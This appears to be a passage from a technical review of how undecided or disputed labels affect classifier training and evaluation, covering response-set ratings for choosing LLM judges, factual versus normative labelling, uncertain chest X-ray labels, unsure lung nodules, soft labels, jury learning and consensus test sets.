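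For example, suppose "fairly sure" multiplies a worker's pay by 1.5 if the answer is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong, while "certain" multiplies it by 1.6 or by zero. On average, "fairly sure" pays more than skipping once the worker's confidence, p, passes 50%, and "certain" pays more than skipping once it passes 62.5%. But "certain" pays more than "fairly sure" only above 83.3%, the point where 1.6p equals 0.5 + p. A worker who is 70% sure should therefore answer "fairly sure", even though "certain" would also pay more than skipping.

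All of these schemes need questions with known answers, so they are less useful for undecidable items than for cases where a right answer exists and some workers lack the knowledge to find it. If a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, the requester has no right answer to score against. If the requester scores it against a gold label anyway, workers do best by predicting that label. A worker who thinks both answers are fine but knows that the requester tends to be strict will answer "toxic" with high confidence and be paid for it. The scheme would reward workers for reporting what they believe the requester thinks instead of what they themselves think of the comment.

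### What a forced choice hides

An item with several acceptable answers needs a different remedy, which is to ask people for all the answers they consider reasonable. Their answers would form the response sets in Guerdan and colleagues' model.

Lapses of attention can alter a rater's set before a forced choice reduces it to one option. For an item i, Guerdan and colleagues write the result as

Oᵢ = Fᵢ(Eᵢθᵢ*)

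Here θᵢ* lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they worked carefully, and Oᵢ lists the share who choose each option. The matrix Eᵢ gives the probability that a lapse turns one response set into another, and Fᵢ gives the probability of picking each option from each set.

Take a comment and the question "Is this toxic?" Suppose that 40% of raters accept only "yes", 60% accept both answers and nobody has a lapse. If those who accept both pick "yes" one time in ten, the recorded share of "yes" is

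0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

If the 60% of raters who accept both answers pick "yes" nine times in ten, the share of "yes" labels is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. The majority label changes from "no" to "yes", although every rater accepts "yes" in both cases and none has changed their mind about which answers are reasonable.

Small features of the form could plausibly cause this kind of shift. A rater who finds both answers reasonable may choose the one at the top of the list, or choose "no" because the instructions warn against removing too much. The recorded share of each answer will then partly reflect the layout or the warning.

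Lapses make the recorded answers harder to interpret. Suppose one in six of the raters who would accept both answers overlooks "yes" and endorses only "no". The response sets become 40% "yes" only, 10% "no" only and 50% both. If raters whose set contains both answers rarely pick "yes", its recorded share falls from 46% to 45%. If they usually pick it, the share falls from 94% to 85%. The same lapse rate therefore causes a fall nine times as large in the second case, and a developer who has only the recorded answers can't tell which case applies.

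A developer also cannot work out from those answers alone how many raters accept both options. Suppose the developer sees 46% "yes" and even knows that raters who accept both answers pick "yes" one time in ten. The share who accept both could still be anything from zero to 60%, which means the share who accept "yes" could be anything from 46% to all of them. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice answers whenever the form has fewer options than there are possible response sets.

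They prefer to close that gap by changing the form. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: "yes", "no" and both. If the form adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, each set has its own option. The instruction is essential because without it, one rater may use "maybe" for a comment with two readings and another may use it for a comment that is mildly rude.

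However, "maybe" in this sense covers raters who think both answers are correct as well as raters who lack the context to choose between them. To tell them apart, a form would have to offer "both are acceptable" and "can't tell" as separate options. Each extra option also gives raters another way to avoid thinking, so the old dispute about "no opinion" applies here.

### Choosing a judge model by its agreement with people

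Guerdan and colleagues developed this model because of a practical problem in choosing "judge" models, the language models that developers often use to rate the output of other AI systems for qualities such as relevance or toxicity. To choose a judge, developers usually ask several people to rate a sample of items, combine the ratings into a gold label for each item, and pick the judge that agrees with the gold labels most often.

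This can go badly wrong when people and judges accept the same answers but pick between them differently. Return to the comment that 40% of raters call "yes" only and 60% consider open to both answers, with "yes" picked one time in ten. Two hypothetical judges rate it many times:

| | Would accept "yes" | Would accept "no" | Picks "yes" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 60% | 46% |
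| Judge A | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Judge B | 46% | 54% | 46% |

Judge A accepts each answer exactly as often as people do, but when it accepts both it usually picks "yes". Judge B never accepts both, but its forced answers match the human ones perfectly, so it would score higher on the standard test. Suppose a website removes comments when at least half of its raters would accept "toxic" as a description. People and judge A would remove this comment, but judge B would leave it up.

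Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the two "would accept" columns instead. For each answer, they square the difference between the judge's figure and the people's figure, then add up the results. Judge A scores 0, which is perfect. Judge B scores 0.54² + 0.06², or about 0.30.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) used 11 existing rating tasks, covering properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, to measure how often such reversals happen. Each judge model received both a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt, and gave ten sampled answers per item. The paper then tested how well the judge ranked highest by a given agreement measure matched people's decisions about which outputs to suppress, and how well it estimated the share of outputs that have a property. The final version covers nine commercial models. Standard validation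 selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

That 31% is the worst case, and it depends on an assumption about people. The datasets contained only forced choices from human raters, so the raters' response sets were unknown. Guerdan and colleagues filled this gap with a number, β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, everyone who picked "no" would also have accepted "yes", so β is 1 and the share who accept "yes" is 0.46 + 0.54 × 1 = 1. If β were 0.3, the share would be about 0.62, and if β were 0, it would be 0.46. A website that removes comments when this share reaches 50% would keep this one if β was below about 0.07 and remove it otherwise.

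The researchers could measure β for the judge models, which had answered both kinds of prompt. On a task about the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 between models. They then tried values for people across the range found in the models. This is a reasonable way to test how sensitive the rankings are, but we still don't know whether real raters have a β of 0.05 or 0.5 on any of these tasks, and the size of the loss depends on it.

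Some reversals don't depend on a high human β. With human β set to zero, so that people's forced choices reveal their full response sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. One of the standard measures ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, and choosing that model would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share, on a scale from 0 to 1. This reversal came from how the judge models resolved their own uncertainty. On the SNLI sentence pairs, however, the standard measure and the estimation test ranked the same judge first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo are old by now, so the example is more useful as evidence that reversals occur than as a guide to which model to use.

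The best measure based on forced choices was a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distribution of human answers with the judge's and heavily penalises a judge for giving little probability to an answer that people often choose. For a fixed set of human answers, it ranks judges in the same order as log loss. It did nearly as well as the response-set measure until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures that first reduce the human answers to a single label did worse even when β was small.

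Developers who already have forced-choice data don't need to collect all their labels again. With just 100 items that had both a forced choice and a response set, the method could estimate the relationship between the two and choose judges almost as well as with full information. These paired ratings were simulated, as were the other human response sets in the experiments. The method also used the same value of β for every item in a task, which is doubtful. Someone who calls a friendly greeting "not toxic" is unlikely to accept "toxic" as well, but someone who calls a bitter joke "not toxic" might. An average over 100 items would overstate the doubt about the greeting and understate it about the joke.

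The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set picks from it with the same probabilities, so a strict moderator and a lenient one who both find a comment borderline are equally likely to call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may differ, and warn that asking for response sets may take people more effort and so cost more.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

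So far only the answer options or the payment have changed, but the wording of the question matters too. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of collecting labels for a system that decides whether something breaks a rule. A developer can ask people whether it breaks the rule, which is a normative question. Or the developer can ask whether certain features are present, which is a factual question, and work out the verdict from the answers.

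Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the second method, which looks more objective, gives the same result as the first. It seems that it should, because if a block of flats bans aggressive dogs and a labeller says that the dog in a photograph looks aggressive, then the dog breaks the rule. The study used four collections of images or text, each paired with a rule. One group of labellers saw the rule and judged whether each item broke it. Another group did not see the rule and reported only whether the relevant features were present.

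The factual questions produced more violations. The average gap between the two sets of labels ranged from about 8 percentage points for photographs of clothing, judged against a dress code, to about 20 points for the dogs. Some people who saw the rule judged that a dog did not break it, although others had described the dog as aggressive. *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, an account from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that large differences remained when the factual group was told more about the setting. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because that group didn't know what their answers were for.

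A labeller may find one of these questions much easier to answer than the other. Someone can be sure that a dog is baring its teeth but unsure whether a landlord should turn it away for that. They can also be unsure whether the dog is growling or yawning, yet sure that a single photograph isn't enough to ban it. The factual question doesn't ask how much evidence a violation requires. People applying a rule usually consider what will happen to whoever breaks it, and may give them the benefit of the doubt. This account of the gap is plausible but unproven, because the experiment measured which answers people gave, not how many people felt unable to decide.

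Part of the gap could also come from how a developer combines factual answers. Suppose a dress code bans any of three features, and labellers wrongly report each one in 5% of the outfits that lack it, independently of the others. A program that counts any reported feature as a violation will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of acceptable outfits. A person who gives one verdict on the whole outfit makes one judgement instead of three, and so has fewer chances to make that kind of mistake.

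The question labellers answer also affects the models trained on their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on factual labels and on normative labels, then compared the models' outputs with people's normative judgements. The models trained on factual labels did worse and wrongly predicted violations more often. Their accuracy was lower still on items that labellers disagreed about. The study also found that the choice of question could matter more than the size of the dataset. A developer who has factual labels may therefore gain more from asking a different question than from buying more factual labels.

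The University of Toronto Faculty of Law notes that developers of several existing systems use factual labels for this kind of judgement, and that these systems are therefore likely to find too many violations. This harms people whose cases a human judge would have excused. The problem may be hard to notice, since a test set built from the same factual questions contains the same excess, and the model will score well on it.

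## What does a classifier learn when undecided cases are dropped, relabelled or kept?

Suppose that radiologists read 1,000 chest scans for signs of a disease. They call 100 clearly positive and 700 clearly negative, and they can't decide about the other 200. Follow-up tests later confirm all 800 firm readings and find the disease in 120 of the undecided patients. The true prevalence is therefore 22%, but a developer who trains a classifier before the follow-up has to do something with the 200 scans, and every simple option gives a wrong figure:

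| Treatment of the 200 undecided scans | Prevalence in the training data |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| Call them negative | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Call them positive | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| (Truth) | 220/1,000 = 22% |

With log loss, a model's probabilities usually average out to the prevalence in its training data, so these errors carry over into its outputs.

Dropping the 200 scans would only make the dataset smaller if the radiologists had hesitated over a random selection of patients. Instead, they reached a decision on 100 of the 220 patients with the disease (45%) and on 700 of the 780 without it (90%). Statisticians say that such labels are missing not at random, which means that whether a label is missing depends on what the label would have been. Here, dropping the undecided scans roughly halves the odds of disease:

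(220/780) × (0.455/0.897) ≈ 1/7

Odds of 1 to 7 correspond to a prevalence of 12.5%. The developer can't detect the problem from the labels alone. If only 25 of the undecided patients had the disease, the file would contain the same 100 positives, 700 negatives and 200 gaps, and dropping the gaps would give the right prevalence.

The harm also depends on what information the model has. If radiologists hesitate only because of something visible in the image, such as a faint shadow, then among scans that look alike, the ones they decided on are a fair sample. A model can still learn the right probability for that appearance, as long as the radiologists decided on some of those scans. The faintest shadows may have no labels, so the model has to extrapolate from clearer ones. The harm is greater if the radiologists also used information that the model lacks, such as the patient's earlier scans.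 Their hesitation can then depend on whether the patient has the disease, even among scans that look identical. If it does, the model will learn wrong probabilities even where it has plenty of labels.

### Five treatments of uncertain X-ray labels

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared these options and two more elaborate ones on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The labels came from a program with hand-written rules, which searched each radiologist's report for 14 observations and marked each one as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. "Uncertain" covers both a radiologist's own doubt ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema") and ambiguous wording, such as "heart size is stable", which doesn't reveal whether the heart was already too large. The program found uncertain mentions less reliably than negative ones, with average scores of 0.77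 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

Uncertain labels are common for some observations. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, is uncertain in 12.78% of studies and positive in only 6.78%. (A study is one examination, which may include several X-rays.) The other 80.44% count as negative. These must include reports that never mention consolidation, because the three shares add up to 100%.

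The simplest treatment, U-Ignore, masks the uncertain labels. For an X-ray X with labels y, the loss is

L(X, y) = −Σₒ 1{yₒ ≠ u} [yₒ log p(Yₒ = 1 | X) + (1 − yₒ) log p(Yₒ = 0 | X)]

where o runs over the 14 observations, u means uncertain, and 1{yₒ ≠ u} is 0 for an uncertain label and 1 otherwise. An X-ray with one uncertain label therefore still contributes to training on the other 13 observations. U-Zeros turns every uncertain label into a negative and U-Ones turns it into a positive. U-SelfTrained first trains a model with U-Ignore, then replaces each uncertain label with that model's predicted probability and trains again. U-MultiClass treats "uncertain" as a third class.

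To see what each treatment aims at, imagine a large group of X-rays that look the same to the model. For one observation, 30% have a positive label, 10% a negative one and 60% an uncertain one. A flexible model with unlimited data would give these probabilities of a positive:

| Treatment | Probability of a positive |
|---|---|
| U-Ignore | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 |
| U-Zeros | 0.3 |
| U-Ones | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
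| U-SelfTrained | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 |

Self-training gives the same result as ignoring the undecided cases, whatever the shares, because it labels them with predictions learned from the decided cases. It therefore can't correct a bias in the decided cases. The three-class model learns that 60% of the labels are uncertain, but Irvin and colleagues discarded that probability at test time and rescaled the other two to add up to 1. In this idealised setting, three of the five treatments (ignoring, self-training and three-class) are therefore equivalent, and any gap between them in practice comes from limited data or imperfect training.

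Irvin and colleagues scored the models on 200 further studies by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals, for the five observations they tested: consolidation, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

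| | U-Ignore | U-Zeros | U-Ones | U-SelfTrained | U-MultiClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.818 (0.759–0.877) | 0.811 (0.751–0.872) | 0.858 (0.806–0.910) | 0.833 (0.776–0.890) | 0.821 (0.763–0.879) |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.828 (0.769–0.888) | 0.840 (0.783–0.897) | 0.832 (0.773–0.890) | 0.831 (0.770–0.891) | 0.854 (0.800–0.909) |
| Consolidation | 0.938 (0.905–0.970) | 0.932 (0.898–0.966) | 0.899 (0.854–0.944) | 0.939 (0.908–0.971) | 0.937 (0.905–0.969) |
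| Edema | 0.934 (0.893–0.975) | 0.929 (0.888–0.970) | 0.941 (0.903–0.980) | 0.935 (0.896–0.974) | 0.928 (0.887–0.968) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 (0.894–0.962) | 0.931 (0.897–0.965) | 0.934 (0.901–0.967) | 0.932 (0.899–0.966) | 0.936 (0.904–0.967) |

All five intervals in each row overlap, but there could still be real differences, because every model scored the same 200 studies and a paired test can detect gaps too small to separate the intervals. Irvin and colleagues tested the best treatment against the worst for each observation. U-Ones beat U-Zeros on atelectasis (p = 0.03) and U-MultiClass beat U-Ignore on cardiomegaly (p < 0.01), but the other three gaps were not significant. Irvin and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but picking the best and worst of five treatments after seeing the scores still makes a large gap more likely by chance. They also used the same 200 studies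 to choose which saved versions of each model to keep.

They attribute the pattern to "uncertain" meaning different things for different observations. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" probably thinks it is there, so U-Ones works well. Radiologists also often describe a finding as "atelectasis versus consolidation". The program marks both as uncertain, but the panel that labelled the 200 studies often chose atelectasis, which would explain why U-Ones did worst on consolidation. (According to the paper's text, U-Zeros is the best treatment for consolidation, but it ranks fourth in the paper's table.) For cardiomegaly, many uncertain cases are borderline hearts, and a model that has to tell them apart from clear cases may learn more about heart size. That fits the idealised comparison, in which U-MultiClass could beat U-Ignore only by learning more from limited data.

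AUROC would not reveal the error in the 1,000-scan example, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of a model's probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The experiment also could not measure how well a model identified cases that the radiologists found uncertain. Three radiologists marked each observation in the 200 studies as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. Irvin and colleagues then merged these marks into yes and no and took a majority vote. A heart that all three radiologists thought was probably enlarged, but were unsure about, therefore counted the same as one that was obviously enlarged.

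The other limit is that Irvin and colleagues trained the three-class model to recognise uncertain cases but discarded its "uncertain" probability when they tested it. Suppose the model gives one X-ray probabilities of 0.15 for positive, 0.05 for negative and 0.80 for uncertain, and gives another 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Rescaling the positive and negative probabilities to sum to 1 gives both X-rays a 0.75 probability of being positive.

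Later studies mostly looked for a better number to put in place of "uncertain". Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, replaced each uncertain label with a random number between 0.55 and 0.85, or between 0 and 0.3. The upper range raised the mean AUROC to 0.874, from 0.860 with all ones, and the lower range raised it to 0.871, from 0.858 with all zeros. These gains are small next to the intervals above, and Pham and colleagues give no intervals for them. They say they chose the ranges by trial and error. Because log loss is linear in the target, the best prediction is the same as if every uncertain label were set to the middle of the range, which is 0.70 for the upper range. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a target of 0.70 would give a prevalence of 24%, close to the truth, but only because 60% of the undecided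 patients happened to have the disease.

In *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*, Agarwal and Sinha (2025) changed each uncertain label to positive or negative at random, with roughly equal odds, which amounts to a target of about 0.5. They report results 2–3% better than the 2019 results for three observations. But they also changed the image size, the length of training and other settings, and compared their models only with the published scores, so the random labelling may have contributed nothing to the gain.

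### Unsure lung nodules as a class of their own

Most studies of lung nodules leave out nodules that radiologists rated indeterminate. *Learning with Unsure Data for Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argued for keeping them under the label "unsure". Doctors already use this category to suggest a follow-up examination when a hasty yes or no could do irreversible harm.

Wu and colleagues treated the three classes as an ordered scale. Ordinary log loss ignores order, so for a benign nodule it doesn't matter whether the model gives its remaining probability to "unsure" or to "malignant". Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Meta Ordinal Regression Forest for Medical Image Classification with Ordinal Labels*, build the order in by replacing the class with two yes-or-no questions:

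| Class | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Worse than benign? | Worse than unsure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | up to 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | between 2.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Malignant | 3.5 or more | 1 | 1 |

If the model outputs a probability of 0.9 that a nodule is worse than benign and 0.2 that it is worse than unsure, the class probabilities are 0.1 for benign, 0.7 for unsure and 0.2 for malignant. The second output can never exceed the first, because a nodule that is worse than unsure is also worse than benign.

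*Meta Ordinal Regression Forest For Learning with Unsure Lung Nodules* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Wu and colleagues' model did better than ordinary two-class training, but that it has extra parameters that take effort to tune. The 2022 paper replaces the network's final layer with a group of decision trees and learns how much weight to give each tree. In its tests, adding unsure nodules to the training data improved the results on test nodules that were all benign or malignant. Discarding unsure nodules therefore seems to waste information even for a developer who only wants two classes, much as the borderline hearts seemed to help in CheXpert.

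The ratings may not form a true order, because some radiologists give a 3 to nodules that the scan shows too poorly to judge, and those nodules don't belong anywhere on a scale from benign to malignant.

All these labels are still radiologists' opinions. In *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) call a nodule "unsure" if no laboratory test has confirmed whether it is benign or malignant, however confident the radiologists were. They combined 330 surgically removed nodules, half benign and half malignant, with 686 from LIDC-IDRI. Even after they excluded LIDC-IDRI nodules on which the radiologists' ratings differed widely, 338 of the 686 had an average rating of 3.

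The model learns to separate benign from malignant nodules using only the confirmed ones. For the others, it learns to predict the radiologists' average rating as a separate task, so nobody has to decide whether a 3 is benign or malignant. Trained on the confirmed nodules alone, the model was 61.5% accurate. Adding the rating task raised accuracy to 67.0%, and also learning to outline the nodules raised it to 69.1%. Accuracy varied by about 3 to 4 points between the five test rounds, so the second gain in particular could be due to chance.

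These figures are far below the 95% that Zhao and colleagues reported for nodules with decided ratings, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues had few confirmed nodules to train on, and the benign ones were probably unusually hard to recognise. Surgeons don't usually remove a nodule that looks harmless, so laboratory results are also missing not at random.

### Soft labels

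When several people label each item, a developer can keep the share of answers for each class instead of a single class. If 60% of people call an animal in a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, the hard label is "cat" and the soft label is (0.6, 0.4). For a soft label p and a model's output q, the log loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ_c p_c log q_c = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

If 60% of people label an image "cat", training on that split pulls the model's probability for "cat" towards 0.6, whereas a hard label would pull it towards 1. The cross-entropy loss is H(p) + KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of people's labels and q is the model's prediction. H(p) depends only on the labels, so training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q). Training on each person's answer separately has the same effect, so the information about disagreement is lost only when the developer takes a majority vote.

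CIFAR-10H, a set of more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs, made soft labels popular in image classification. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Peterson and colleagues in which soft labels helped image classifiers classify pictures unlike those in their training data.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers three datasets. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs of the kind found in SNLI, POPQUORN contains politeness ratings, and the third is a subset of CIFAR-10H that over-represents disputed photographs. Singh and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained model, and repeated each run ten times.

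| Dataset | Labellers per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI, and the differences on the other two datasets are well within the noise. The divergence fell on all three, as expected, because soft-label training minimises it. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but in their table the reduction is 32% only for the photographs, and 13% and 16% for the other two datasets.

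A less circular test is whether the model is more uncertain about the items that people disagree on. Singh and colleagues measured the correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of the human answers. On ChaosNLI the correlation rose from 0.13 with hard labels to 0.28 with soft ones, and on the photographs from 0.35 to 0.49. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation, so Singh and colleagues overstate the match when they write that models trained on soft labels "are uncertain precisely where humans are".

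They also argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of answers is itself the correct target for training. Gruber and colleagues are more cautious, because disagreement in any real set of answers includes both legitimate variation and mistakes, and a soft label preserves both. The shares are also imprecise when there are few labellers. If people are evenly divided, the share among seven labellers has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred.

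Researchers who collect many new answers per item also correct some wrong labels, so a model may improve because its majority labels are better, whether or not it sees the shares. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of better labels from the effect of the shares. They asked 480 people to label images of digits, some handwritten and some generated by a program to be ambiguous, with about six people per image. They trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, and tested them against the new majority labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, the most capable of their three small networks. "Agreed" images are those that every labeller labelled the same way.

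| Images | From original to new majority labels | From majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Generated, agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Generated, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

On the handwritten digits, relabelling changed the majority for only about 3% of images, so nearly all the gain came from the soft labels. On the generated digits, it changed the majority for about a third. There, results on the agreed images improved by almost 19 points, mostly because of better labels, but a study without the middle step would have attributed the whole improvement to soft labels. Soft labels still helped in every row. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that results from simple digits and small networks are weak evidence about medical images or language, where people hesitate for other reasons.

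### An even split and a shared doubt

A soft label records how labellers' answers divide, which is different from how sure each labeller is. A comment gets a soft label of 0.5 for "threat" if labellers are certain but evenly split. It also gets 0.5 if every labeller is torn and the developer counts each as half a yes. The first case might require a decision about whose standard applies and the second might require more context, but training pushes the model towards the same output for both.

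Soft labels can also hide people's uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. One of their soft labels gives a "yes" a weight of 1 and an "unsure" a weight of 0.5, then scales each person's weights to add up to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes 2/3 of a vote to 4 and 1/3 to 9. But someone who answers "unsure" to 7 and "no" to everything else contributes a full vote to 7, because the scaling turns 0.5 into 1. If everybody answers this way, the soft label gives 7 a probability of 100% although nobody was sure.

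Pavlovic and colleagues found images of both kinds. Some had divided labels without a single "unsure", probably through careless answers, and some had unanimous labels although a few people had expressed doubt. They could tell because they stored a second number for each image, the share of people who had chosen "unsure" at least once:

| Answers from ten people | Soft label for "yes" | Share unsure |
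|---|---|---|
| Five certain of yes, five certain of no | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten torn between yes and no | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten leaning to yes but unsure | 1 | 1 |

The models were not given this second number during training. Even so, LeNet's confidence on the handwritten digits correlated with it at −0.70 after training on soft labels, compared with −0.47 after training on majority labels. Doubt and disagreement tend to go together on digits, so a model can learn one from the other, but a correlation across the whole dataset doesn't help with a particular image where the two differ.

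Gruber and colleagues describe a label that is a distribution over the possible shares rather than a single share. Instead of 0.75, for example, the label might be Beta(8, 3.5), a curve that peaks near 0.74 and whose width shows how far the true share could plausibly be from that peak. Such a label can distinguish three yeses out of four from 75 out of 100, which both have a soft label of 0.75.

A Beta distribution can also distinguish an even split from shared doubt, but only if people were able to abstain. Suppose we start from a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), and add one to the first number for each yes and one to the second for each no. Five yeses and five noes give Beta(6, 6), which is concentrated around 0.5, while ten abstentions leave the curve flat. If the form had forced those ten people to guess, their answers would probably have given something close to Beta(6, 6) too. An item nobody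 has looked at also has a flat curve, so it is safest to record the number of yeses, noes and abstentions.

### Modelling each labeller

A different approach is to predict what each labeller would say and combine the answers afterwards. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) model every labeller in a dataset. A developer then specifies a jury, for instance by reserving half the seats for labellers from a certain group. For each new input, the system repeatedly draws a jury that fits the specification, predicts each juror's answer and averages the answers. The verdict is the median of the juries' averages.

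With a jury, the developer has to decide how much each group's judgements count, instead of leaving that to who signed up for the labelling work. Suppose that 80% of people who have been targets of online abuse would call a comment toxic, against 20% of everyone else, and that the first group makes up a tenth of the labellers. An ordinary soft label would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. A jury with equal numbers from both groups would average 0.5, which is neither more nor less accurate.

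Modelling individuals could also help to separate a split from a shared doubt, even when the form allowed no abstentions. Let qᵢ be the probability that labeller i answers "yes" to inputs of a certain kind, and let q be the average over labellers. The total uncertainty about an answer divides into two parts:

q(1 − q) = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + variance of qᵢ

If five labellers always say yes and five always say no, the labels have a total variance of 0.25, all of it from differences between labellers. If ten labellers each toss a coin, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from randomness in each labeller's own answers. A soft label gives only q, the overall probability of a yes, which is 0.5 in both cases.

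In practice, nobody labels the same comment dozens of times, so the model has to estimate qᵢ from a labeller's answers to similar comments. If it has seen too few of those answers, it may predict 0.5 for a labeller who has a firm view, and that prediction will look the same as one for a labeller who is undecided. A coin toss also doesn't show whether the labeller lacked context or found both answers acceptable.

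### Test sets of agreed cases

Developers also make these choices when they build a test set, which affects what they can find out about a model. Suppose radiologists decided on 800 of 1,000 scans, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of those, or 760. Its accuracy over all 1,000 scans is 76% if it is wrong about every undecided scan and 96% if it is right about every one. If developers drop the undecided scans from the test set, they can't tell where in that range the accuracy falls.

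There is good evidence that a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how far people agree about the images it is tested on. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes three new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers. They were built by a procedure similar to the original, and each photograph was given a selection frequency, the share of people who picked it when asked which photographs showed a given class. One test set had a similar range of frequencies to the original, one had photographs above a threshold of 0.7, and one had the most frequently selected photographs. When the photographs were divided into five bands by selection frequency, accuracy varied greatly between bands for both the original and the new photographs.

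Two developers can build test sets in nearly the same way and get different scores because one required more agreement among labellers. If a model is right about 95% of the photographs that nearly everyone selects and 60% of the rest, it scores 91.5% on a test set with nine in ten of the first kind and 77.5% on one with equal numbers of each. But sometimes people may rarely select a photograph because its label is wrong rather than because they couldn't decide.

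Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet on images of handwritten digits, using either the original labels or soft labels. On the images that everyone agreed about, accuracy was 93.9% with the original labels and 95.2% with soft labels, and the divergence between LeNet's probabilities and the human answers was almost the same, at 0.178 and 0.181. On the disputed images, which made up about 40% of the total, accuracy was 73.9% with the original labels and 76.6% with soft labels, and the divergence fell from 2.21 to 0.67. A developer who filtered out the disputed images before testing would conclude that soft labels make hardly any difference.

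Filtering out disputed cases may also change which model scores best. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, gave six models 300 TikTok posts about a German state election and asked five questions about each. Labellers mostly agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, but not on whether it was intolerant or on two questions about what kind of entertainment it offered. The largest and medium-sized Gemma 3 models did about equally well on the questions labellers agreed on. On intolerance, the medium-sized model's answers were much closer to the share of labellers who gave each answer, with an error of 0.17 against 0.31 for the largest model.

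Ruiz and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on consensus can overstate what models can do, and that larger models often do worse where people disagree. The evidence on size is mixed, since in the other family they tested, Qwen 2.5 VL, the largest model did best on both entertainment questions. The agreed and disputed sets also contain different questions and use different measures of success, so the gap between them may have causes other than disagreement.

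Developers who add the undecided cases back to the test set still have to decide how to score them. If a scan has no known answer, accuracy is undefined for it, and a forced label would reward the model for matching a guess. Developers can wait for a follow-up test where one exists, or compare the model's probabilities with all of people's answers, including abstentions. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 for a scan on which every radiologist abstained, it has made a mistake that testing on decided cases or forcing a label would not reliably reveal.

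## Should a classifier answer, abstain or defer when people cannot decide?

A classifier in use will eventually receive inputs of the kind its labellers couldn't decide, and its developers can choose among four policies for them. The classifier can output a prediction that people couldn't decide, which requires "can't tell" labels in the training data, as in the three-class training that Irvin and colleagues tried on chest X-rays. It can abstain when its own probabilities are too close together. It can defer by passing the input to a person. Or it can output the most probable label anyway.

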